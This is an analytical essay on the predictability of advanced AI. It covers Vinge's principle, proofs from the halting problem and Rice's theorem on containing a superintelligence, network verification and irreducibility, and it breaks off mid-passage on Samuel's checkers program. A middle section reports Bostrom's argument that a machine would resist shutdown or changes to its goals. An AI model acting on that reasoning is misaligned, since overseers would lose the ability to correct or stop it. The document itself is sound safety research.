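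The 2026 model fails Bostrom's test because a superintelligence must be far ahead of people in nearly every area, and beating experts at some tasks falls well short of that. Getting some easy things wrong would not by itself disqualify the model. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all" allows a few gaps, so a superintelligence could in principle fail to solve a puzzle that an eight-year-old can solve.

Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense implies superhuman performance at most mental tasks. It very nearly implies AGI, but not under every definition. A superintelligent oracle that never acts on its own would not meet the Charter's requirement that AGI be "highly autonomous", and a superintelligence whose one weakness was long-term memory would score at most 90 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A chess engine is superhuman at chess but is not an AGI. The median machine is an AGI, at least as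 Legg and Goertzel define it, but not a superintelligence. Inferring superintelligence from AGI requires the further claim about self-improvement, which could be false. Having a mind neither implies any of these abilities nor follows from them, since a robot with a dog's mind could do very little office work and a mindless machine might do all of it.

These differences affect which systems an argument about unpredictability covers. If programmers cannot predict the actions of a machine that is better than they are at a task, the argument covers narrow systems as well as AGI and superintelligence. Deep Blue's makers, for example, could not predict its chess moves.

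## The argument that a less intelligent mind cannot predict a more intelligent one

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves because they had set out to build something that played better chess than they did. Bostrom and Yudkowsky base a general argument on this case. If machines could do only what people explicitly tell them, the programmers would have had to type in a move for every possible position. Chess has far too many positions for that. Even with unlimited time, the programmers would have typed in the moves they thought best, and no programmer on the team could have beaten Garry Kasparov, the world champion.

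Instead, the programmers wrote a program that looked ahead through possible continuations and chose moves that led to good positions. They no longer knew how it would answer a particular attack on its king, because it worked out where each move might lead more accurately than they could. But they still had good grounds to predict that its moves would tend to lead to positions that count as wins under the rules, which is a prediction about outcomes rather than exact actions.

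Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect the same of AGI, with much more at stake. People do millions of different things to feed themselves, from planting rice to driving taxis, and only the result of these actions can be described briefly. Nobody could list all the safe actions of an AGI either, because it would face situations that no human has yet met. Its designers would have to define good behaviour by its consequences, such as nobody coming to harm, and the AGI would have to work out those consequences itself. Its specific behaviour may therefore be unpredictable "even if the programmers do everything right".

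They compare the designers to an engineer who has no idea whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises that it is very safe. They admit this sounds bad, but find it hard to see what other assurance anyone could give about a general intelligence. However, they say the behaviour may be unpredictable *apart from its safety*, because designers might be able to verify what the machine is trying to achieve without knowing how it will do so. Yampolskiy, who rules out perfectly safe AI, makes no such exception.

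### Vinge's principle and Vingean uncertainty

The argument is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, quotes his account of trying to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the attempt, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Although an author can easily give a character a faster car than his own, he can't give the character better ideas than he can think of himself. He can partly get around this limit by spending a month on a reply that the character gives at once.

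Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the same move. The entry adds the important qualification that it means prediction "without machine aid".

*Vingean uncertainty* is our state of mind when we try to predict a more intelligent agent. As a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. If you were playing Deep Blue, you could write down a probability for every move it might make before each of its turns. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. If you give a knight move a 10 per cent chance, you expect either machine to make it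 one time in ten.

Your forecasts of the next move are therefore identical for the two machines, yet you should expect to do much better against RandomBlue, because sooner or later it will draw one of the poor moves you thought unlikely. A surprising move is good news if RandomBlue plays it but worrying if Deep Blue does, because Deep Blue has probably found something good that you missed.

The example shows that a strong player's unpredictability is different from randomness. It also shows that you forecast the result from your knowledge of how Deep Blue selects its moves, not by adding up the probabilities you assigned to individual moves, which leave that knowledge out.

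### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of the conclusion and derives something impossible. With its hidden steps written out, it runs:

1. A superintelligence is smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
3. Anyone who can accurately predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
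5. This person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts step 1.
6. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Step 1 is a definition slightly stronger than the usual one. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows a few domains in which the machine is no better than people, and the proof would not apply in those domains.

Steps 3 and 4 use "make the same decisions" in different senses, though each step looks reasonable. If a superintelligence announced each decision an hour in advance and always kept its word, a child could predict its decisions perfectly. The child could also make the same decisions by copying the announcements, so step 3 would hold. But the child would not be superintelligent, so step 4 would fail. People who cheat at online chess by copying an engine's moves similarly match its decisions without having its ability.

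Yampolskiy could fix step 4 by requiring people to reach the decisions unaided. Then step 3 fails, because the child can predict the decisions without being able to reach them unaided. The proof works only if people must also make the prediction unaided, as Arbital requires. That is a sensible claim about what people can do in their heads, but it doesn't cover programmers who use computers to make predictions.

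A reader's comment under Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle objects that somebody could, in theory, predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all of its calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working at one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce a single second of its search. The reader suspects that the principle depends on a time limit, which seems right for any program whose code we have.

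With a second computer, programmers can avoid the time limit by running a copy of the program first, as they can for a single chatbot reply. But a copy of a superintelligence would be as intelligent as the original, so a laboratory that ran one to find out whether the original was safe would already be taking the risk, unless it could keep the copy isolated.

The proof also allows for predicting most of a superintelligence's decisions without a copy. The contradiction in step 5 arises only if the person matches all the decisions, or at least all those in which the machine's superiority shows. A nurse who has worked with a brilliant doctor for ten years might correctly predict 95 of the doctor's next 100 prescriptions. That would not make the nurse as good a doctor, because the other five patients may be the ones who needed a brilliant doctor.

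Yampolskiy's wording fits this weaker reading. His definition allows statistical predictions that are better than chance, and the title of the published version refers to "All Actions". He also suggests using the difference in intelligence between us and a system to estimate how much it will surprise us, but the proof does not support this claim about how often predictions fail.

### Two attempts to strengthen the proof

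*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* calls earlier arguments of this kind brief and rather informal, and defines "smart" more definitely in terms of how accurately an agent models its environment. Intelligent agents need a good model, meaning some internal way of predicting what will happen if they act, and more intelligent agents have more accurate models. The essay argues that to predict such an agent's actions, we would have to capture what its model predicts, and we cannot do that with a less accurate model of our own. On this account, prediction becomes steadily harder as machines improve, with no sudden change at superintelligence.

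The gradual version is more useful to developers, who will have to deal with many systems on the way to superintelligence. But a predictor seldom needs to know everything the agent knows. A passenger who knows only that the airport is across the river and that there is one bridge can predict that a navigation system's route to the airport will use the bridge, even though the system stores every street in the city.

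The essay also argues that a predictor is unlikely to make up for a worse model by being faster or simpler, because intelligent agents will themselves have been under pressure to become fast and efficient, and artificial networks are already much faster than people. This is a fair point about a person working alone, but it matters less if she has computers.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no fairly simple procedure can exist for predicting whether an AI's behaviour would be safe. Their premise is that no intelligent agent can be certain of the result of its deliberation before it deliberates. They concede that an outsider with detailed knowledge of somebody's brain could in principle predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but they doubt that the person could predict their own choice. If there were a fairly simple procedure for predicting safety,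 a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation in advance, which would contradict the premise.

The only support given for the premise is its intuitive appeal, and the premise seems false for the broad questions that matter most to safety. Someone planning a dinner may not know what she will cook, but she can be practically certain that she won't decide to poison her guests. If "certain" means that no conceivable argument could change her mind, the premise may be true, but then the argument doesn't rule out a safety test that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

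### Forty moves in a row

Chess makes it possible to put numbers on the difference between predicting actions and predicting outcomes. Players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a difference of 700 points, roughly the gap between a strong club player and a world champion, E is about 0.98. That could mean 98 wins and 2 losses in a hundred games, or 96 wins and 4 draws. Someone who knows only the players' ratings can therefore predict the result with confidence.

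Now suppose a spectator tries to guess each move just before the champion makes it. Each guess has a 0.6 probability of being right, independent of the others. The 0.6 is assumed for illustration, so the table shows the results for other probabilities.

| Chance of guessing each move | Correct guesses in 40 moves, on average | Chance of guessing all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
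| 0.6 | 24 | 1 in 750 million |
| 0.8 | 32 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 1 in 68 |
| 0.99 | 39.6 | 2 in 3 |

Real guesses are not independent. In a game full of forced exchanges, the spectator may guess nearly every move, so perfect runs would happen more often than the table suggests. But unless she is right almost every time, she is unlikely to predict a whole game exactly. She would do even worse if she had to write down all forty moves before the game began, because she would also have to guess the opponent's replies.

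The spectator can still predict roughly how many moves she will guess correctly. With a 0.6 chance of guessing each move, she will get between 18 and 30 of the forty right in more than nineteen games out of twenty. She can also forecast who will win, though she has almost no chance of predicting the exact game.

Her guesses also show why predicting most decisions does not require equal ability. If she played the moves she expected from a champion, about sixteen of her forty would differ from the champion's. Many of those might be just as good, but a single blunder among them could lose her the game.

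### Predictable experts and unpredictable pinballs

Superior intelligence doesn't always make a system hard to predict. A superintelligence asked for 17 times 23 will say 391 if it wants to answer correctly. When a chess position allows only one legal move, a beginner can predict what the best engine will do. Greater skill may even make a player easier for a skilled observer to predict. A grandmaster may well find another grandmaster's moves easier to guess than a beginner's, because a position usually has only a few good moves but many bad ones.

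Tic-tac-toe is the standard example of a game in which superhuman play is impossible. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can play the game perfectly too. We can't predict every move a machine will make, since a perfect player may have several equally good moves, but it cannot use a strategy that we would fail to understand.

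Unintelligent things can also be very hard to predict. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes how remarkable it is to know the outcome of a process without knowing its steps. One reader replied that pinball works the same way, since nobody can easily calculate a ball's path off the bumpers but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another mentioned the thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees, although nobody can say exactly when it will switch the heating on without knowing the weather and how many people will be in the room.

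An AI can also surprise people while being less capable than they are overall. Arbital explains that the AI may search among strategies that people have difficulty exploring, and suggests that this accounts for most stories about programs doing something unexpected. If so, such stories are poor evidence that the programs were smarter than their programmers.

A difference in intelligence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for unpredictability, which depends largely on the setting. The entry *rich domain* calls a setting rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to find all the best strategies, and if we can't easily use its known rules to set firm limits on what could happen. Its scale of examples runs from tic-tac-toe through chess and Go to the human brain, the internet and the real world.

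In his 2015 entry on *cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky uses the term for an agent whose possible strategies we cannot all hold in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice knows the program cannot affect anything else in the room. That would change if it could send emails or hire people.

In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent relies on facts we don't know, so we would not recognise its plan as a good one even if we saw it. People in the eleventh century could have understood a plan to cool a house with river water, but they could not have told from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would work, because they lacked the necessary physics. Strong uncontainability affects the prediction of outcomes as well as individual steps, because someone who does not know that a result is possible will not think to guard against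 it.

### When outcome prediction works

*Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you have never seen. You can't predict any of his turns, but you are confident that you will arrive, because you believe that he wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough to follow it. If he secretly wants you to stay another week, his driving skill doesn't help you predict that you will reach the airport.

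Knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict whether it will achieve that goal. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) points out that inspecting Deep Blue might reveal that it searches for winning positions, but could not establish that it would beat Kasparov. The result also depends on Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal equally well in both matches against him, but it lost the first in 1996 and won the second in 1997 by only 3½ points to 2½.

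When one player's advantage is large enough, the opponent matters less to the outcome. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers a match between DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero and all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day. No such match has been held, but the writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. The bet looks good because AlphaZero has a known goal and a long record of games. A new superintelligence would have no record, and its goal might be uncertain.

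Doubts about the goal are especially serious for trained networks. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that we can know the next move of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, will help it win without knowing what the move will be. They object to applying this reasoning to advanced AI, because we would also have to predict whether a trained network has the goal its developers intended. They grant that building a known goal directly into the system would solve the problem. That seems too generous, since Deep Blue was built to win at chess and still lost its first match against Garry Kasparov.

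Chess is also unusual in that only the result counts, as long as the moves are legal. Your friend could get you to the airport by driving through red lights, and your prediction that you would arrive in time would still be correct. Yampolskiy applies this point to AI in general. An AI could reach any desirable state of the world in countless ways, and he thinks most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Outside games, then, someone who relies on predicting outcomes has to consider everything that matters, including damage along the way, and not just whether the machine will achieve its goal.

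### What people expect to know about a superintelligence

Vinge at first used stronger language than his principle requires. In 1993 he wrote that science fiction writers who tried to imagine the world after superhuman machines met an "opaque wall across the future." The economist Robin Hanson later invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. An open discussion followed in September 1998.

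In his reply, Vinge (1998) said that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Another participant suggested that a being whose actions we could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there was "a vast region of predictability" between a toy and something incomprehensible.

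The safest predictions about a more intelligent machine do not depend on its goals. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. If our chemistry is right, for example, no machine, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. These predictions could still fail if some of our science is wrong, as some of the science of earlier centuries was.

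Bostrom's contribution to the 1998 debate, which Yampolskiy also quotes, was much bolder. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This assumes it would want to expand. He also thought competing superintelligences would behave in some of the ways economists expect rational agents to behave, and that we might predict a great deal more if we knew what values their creators would give them.

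In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives. If its designers succeed in giving it a stable goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it began as a digital copy of a human mind, it may keep that person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even if we know almost nothing about its final goal, we can ask what would be useful for a wide range of goals. A machine can usually do more for its goal if it survives and nobody changes the goal, so it has a reason to prevent its destruction and any change to its goal.

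Bostrom thinks this last method works better for more intelligent machines, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. If he is right, greater intelligence can make a machine's general aims easier to predict but its individual actions harder.

The tendencies this method identifies have exceptions. Bostrom mentions that an agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises. A machine whose only goal was to finish one calculation would have little reason to preserve itself afterwards. Where the tendencies hold, people can use them to foresee a danger but not to work out how to counter it. For example, the operators of a superintelligence might correctly predict that it would resist being switched off but have no idea how.

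## The argument from the limits of computation

Yampolskiy's proof covers people who predict unaided, while programmers can use computers. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no computer can answer certain questions about programs in every case. Some writers conclude from this that advanced AI must be unpredictable even to a programmer with unlimited computing power.

### The halting problem

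A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 and then stops is said to *halt*. A program that repeats the same instruction forever does not. The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always works out, in a finite time, whether the program will halt on that input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that there is no such procedure. In modern terms, the proof runs:

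1. Suppose somebody has written the procedure and called it Halts. It always answers yes or no, and it is always right.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary. Given the text of a program P, Contrary asks Halts whether P would halt if it received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops at once.
4. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Halts answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever. If Halts answers that it will loop forever, it stops.
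5. Halts is wrong either way, which contradicts step 1, so nobody can write it.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Contrary to an author who checks a library catalogue to see whether he will write a sequel, and then does the opposite.

The proof rules out a procedure that always finishes and is right about every program. It does not rule out a procedure that sometimes answers "don't know" but is otherwise always right, or one that works for most of the programs people write.

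We cannot always find out whether a program halts by running it. If it stops after an hour, we have the answer, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to properties of a program's behaviour in general, where behaviour means which outputs the program gives for which inputs. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. One example from Melo and colleagues is whether a program ever outputs the letter X.

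Rice's theorem applies to safety because safety depends on what a system does. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text. For example, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a procedure can easily check whether the description of a machine has at most 100 states.

Yampolskiy summarises the theorem as saying that no effective method can decide whether "a program" will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. This is correct only if it means that no single method works for every program, since anyone can work out what some programs will do, such as one that runs a thermostat with two rules.

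### A program that does harm if another program stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to dangerous machines. They imagine a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R will harm people when its input is D, the state of the world. A guard could consult Harm and run only the programs it cleared. To show that Harm cannot be right in every case, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which does two things:

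1. It runs some program T on an input I, isolated from the outside world so that T can't hurt anyone.
2. If T ever finishes, it carries out HarmHumans, an operation that harms people.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on input I. Anyone who had Harm could therefore find out whether T halts on I by checking whether HaltHarm is harmful. This would work for every T and I and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

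The proof is valid, but it does not depend on intelligence. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can tell, for every office program, whether it will ever delete a file. To apply the reasoning to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program that any computer can run, and that it has at least one harmful operation available. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

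They accept that people can predict whether some programs will halt, and note that we use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and say that any judgement of whether a machine is harmful must have at least a small error rate.

That is too pessimistic about one kind of error. Alfonseca and colleagues require the guard to stop every harmful program and run every harmless one. A guard that ran only programs with a correct proof of safety would reject many harmless ones, but it would never run a harmful one, as long as the proof used the right definition of harm. This would sacrifice some usefulness, as Alfonseca and colleagues recognise when they discuss sealing a superintelligence off completely, but computability theory doesn't establish how much must be lost.

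### From every program to this program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that engineers work with particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved far more complicated software correct, including an operating system.

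Turing showed that every procedure for deciding whether programs halt gets some program wrong, but different procedures can fail on different programs. The argument for unpredictability mistakenly infers that there is a single program that every procedure gets wrong. For any one program and input, either a procedure that always answers "it halts" or one that always answers "it doesn't" must be right. We may not know which, but that is due to our ignorance about the program, not Turing's theorem.

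*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* explicitly argues from Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. Gödel's theorem says that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. The paper's conclusion is doubtful because a system that can run programs that are hard to predict need not spend its time running them. CSER makes this point about people, who could carry out any program with pencil and paper but usually do things for reasons that others can follow.

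Still, particular programs can be extremely hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with the *busy beaver* problem, which concerns Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Some machines with n internal states and two symbols eventually stop when started on a blank tape, and S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of them takes. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because anyone who knew S(n) could run any n-state, two-symbol machine on a blank tape for that many steps and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never stop.

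When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines halt. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since resolved all of these cases and proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). The team had to decide whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Since no universal method exists, they wrote many partial ones, each suited to a large family of machines, and used a proof-checking program to verify the result. These methods failed on only 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop.

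The successes may not go much further. Blanchard and colleagues report that whether some six-state machines halt is still unknown and looks mathematically hard to settle. Researchers have built a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. The conjecture has been open since 1742. Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if the axioms of a standard version of set theory contradict one another. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms alone.

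CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That is true of the machines built to encode Goldbach's conjecture and set theory, but less true of the 13 hard-to-analyse five-state machines, which nobody designed and which were found by searching through all the small machines. Nobody designs the rules inside a trained network by hand either, so developers can't assume that a network will be easy to analyse just because they didn't try to make it hard.

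### Programs that always stop

Melo and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by design. Developers would start with components that they had proved to have the right property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, instead of testing an arbitrary system for safety. One required property would be halting, which a counter can guarantee by ending the program after a fixed number of steps. If every run ends and there are finitely many possible inputs, someone could in principle run the system on all of them and check the results.

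Melo and colleagues also suggest adding a judge, a program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The code that blocks any refund above the purchase price is one example. They admit that the main difficulty is writing a judge that covers everything people care about. They also say that guaranteeing that a system will halt only makes it possible in principle to find out whether it does what its designers want, and doesn't ensure that it will.

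The halting problem arises only for idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, so without new input it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A larger computer could find out which. Melo and colleagues think this helps little, because the larger computer would need a still larger one to check it, and because there are too many states to check. A million bits, far less memory than a phone has, gives 2^1,000,000 states. They suggest aiming for closer to 2^80, which a billion processors, each checking a billion states a second, could check in two weeks.

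Gumbau Mezquita replies that designs of this kind guarantee too little. He accepts that a procedure can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though it may take impossibly long. But he is concerned that if a system rewrites itself, its safety certificate may not hold for the new version. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that a certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour, and that such a system is narrow AI, not AGI.

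This result is also about every system at once, but the designers of a particular system can restrict its changes to parts that the guarantee doesn't depend on. If the payment limit is in separate code that the shop's agent cannot alter, the limit holds however much the agent changes. Gumbau Mezquita counts such protections as a sacrifice, but an agent that cannot raise its own payment limit could still learn any trade. His conclusion also depends on including open-ended self-modification in the meaning of AGI, and the definitions from OpenAI, Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not include it. He is right, however, that a proof covers only the version that somebody checked, so developers who retrain a model have to redo the proof.

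### One pass, and an agent in a loop

Most chatbots use a type of neural network called a *transformer*. A transformer computes the scores for the next token in a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and then stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise for this step. A whole reply takes many such steps, and in theory the model might never produce the token that ends the text, so operators cut replies off at a maximum length.

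The real obstacle is the number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different prompts of twenty tokens. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^74 years. This obstacle doesn't depend on the model's intelligence, since a very poor chatbot with the same vocabulary accepts just as many prompts.

A huge number of inputs doesn't always prevent a proof either. There are nearly 10^100 ways to choose two fifty-digit numbers, but engineers can still prove that a circuit adds every pair correctly, because addition follows a simple pattern from one digit to the next. A proof about a language model would need some comparable pattern in the model's weights, and training doesn't produce one that people can readily find.

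The halting problem applies again when a model runs as an agent. Melo and colleagues explain that a model that always finishes its reply can still be part of a loop that never ends. Suppose a user asks an agent to search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and to stop when it finds one. Given unlimited time and memory, the agent would stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Some developers lengthen the loops on purpose. Melo and colleagues describe a technique in which software suppresses the token that would end a model's reasoning and inserts the word "Wait", so that the model continues.

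CSER's advice was to build AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is harder to follow now that companies sell agents that write and run code. But limiting an agent's steps still guarantees that it stops. For example, the scaffolding can allow at most 1,000 calls to the model and give every tool a time limit. The operator still doesn't know what the agent will have done by the time it stops. Its actions may depend on customers, websites and other things outside the program, so a proof about the agent has to hold whatever they do.

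### What verifiers can prove about a network

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For neural networks, that property is often *robustness*. For example, a verifier might try to prove that an image network will give a picture the same label if each pixel becomes lighter or darker by up to ε. Tests can't establish this, because they cover only some of the possible changes.

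A network with two units shows how the proofs work. Its inputs, x and y, each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes max(0, x − y), the other computes max(0, y − x), and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.3.

A quick method bounds each unit separately. Neither can exceed 0.2, so the method shows only that the output is at most 0.4, which is too loose to prove the property. A slower method splits the problem into cases. If x is at least as large as y, the second unit gives 0, and if y is larger, the first unit does. The output is at most 0.2 in both cases, so the property holds.

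Units of this kind, called ReLUs, are either active or give 0, so n of them have up to 2^n combinations of states. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying networks of ReLUs is *NP-complete*. In practice, every known method that always gives an answer can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The result concerns the worst case, and the same researchers verified properties of networks for ACAS Xu, a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Those networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, but each had only 300 ReLUs.

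Verification tools have improved since, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the next round tested both the tools' speed and their ability to handle larger networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) borrows methods that developers use to spread the training of very large language models over many chips.

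How large a network these tools can verify depends on the property being checked. When ε is tiny, few cases need splitting because most units stay active or inactive throughout the range, but a larger ε leaves many more. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between handling large networks and being sure to reach an answer. Their verifier tightens upper and lower bounds on the worst possible result as it splits the problem into cases. They tested it on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

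That is still a long way from a guarantee about a chatbot with billions of weights. The larger difficulty may be specifying the property to prove, since "gives no dangerous advice" is much harder to express in terms of the network's output scores than "the label stays the same". A proof of robustness also doesn't show that the label is correct. A network might label a picture of a cow on a beach as a camel, and provably keep that label under any small enough change to the picture.

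### Irreducible systems and coarser descriptions

Wolfram calls a computation irreducible if there is no shortcut to its result. This limit differs from Turing's because even a computation that is certain to finish can be irreducible.

His best-known examples are *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells that change together, step by step, by a fixed rule. In rule 110, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. These two instructions produce patterns so intricate that, with a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation. Researchers regard it as irreducible. Yampolskiy takes Wolfram's principle to mean that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of programs without running them.

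Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked at what happens when the observer wants less detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they group neighbouring cells into blocks, replace each block with a single cell, and look for a rule that the new cells follow. If f is the original rule, P is the replacement of blocks by cells and g is the new rule, they need:

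P(f^N(x)) = g(P(x))

Running the original rule on row x for N steps and then simplifying the result must give the same row as simplifying x first and then running the new rule once.

A much easier automaton than rule 110 shows how this can work. In it, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. We can group the cells in pairs and call a pair black if both its cells are. After two steps, a pair is black only if it and both neighbouring pairs were black at the start, so the pairs follow the same rule as the cells. Someone who only wants to know which pairs are black can therefore follow half as many cells for half as many steps, but she can't tell a pair with one black cell from a pair with none.

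Israeli and Goldenfeld found such simplifications for automata of every type in Wolfram's classification, including some irreducible ones. *Prediction* (2010) reports that even rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable, and compares this with the air in an office. Physicists can predict the air's temperature and pressure, although nobody can follow one of its 10^25 molecules for more than a few collisions.

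So a system that is irreducible at the level of single steps may still be predictable at another level. Someone can be nearly sure that a chatbot will answer an English question in English without computing any of its tokens. But Israeli and Goldenfeld had to find a suitable simplification for each automaton, and their result doesn't guarantee that a given language model has a useful simplification. The simplification also has to keep whatever matters to the person making the forecast. Heating an office requires knowing only the average behaviour of the molecules, but a description of an agent's average behaviour could leave out a one-in-a-million action that does serious harm.

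## The argument that programmers do not write what a learning machine learns

The limits of computation apply to every program, including those that people write line by line. Another argument for unpredictability applies only to machines that learn. It starts from a remark Ada Lovelace made in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

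Lovelace was describing where the engine's results come from, not whether anyone knows them in advance, though people often take her to mean that a computer cannot surprise its programmer. Someone who orders the engine to multiply two twenty-digit numbers knows the method but needs the engine to find the answer.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark did not rule out a machine that could learn. He said machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out their behavior too hastily or not at all. He thought people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

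More calculation would have prevented surprises of this kind. Earlier in the paper, Turing pointed out that anyone with a complete table of a machine's states can predict what it will do, and that a second computer could make the prediction. But the Manchester computer he used stored about 165,000 binary digits, so its table would have had about 10^50,000 rows. In practice, the second computer would have to simulate the first step by step.

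Without access to the program, even that is impossible. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its replies to old ones. The program didn't learn anything, so a machine can be unpredictable in this way without learning.

Turing then proposed building a simple "child" program and teaching it with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Similarly, schoolteachers can't describe the state of a pupil's brain, but they often know which sums the pupil will get wrong.

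### Wiener, Samuel and a game of checkers

By 1960, Arthur Samuel had written a program for IBM that learned to play checkers. After 8 or 10 hours of play, it was better than he was. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of board features that might matter, but he did not tell it how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

A simplified version with two features shows what the program learned. Suppose it scores each position by the formula

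score = a × (extra pieces) + b × (extra available moves)

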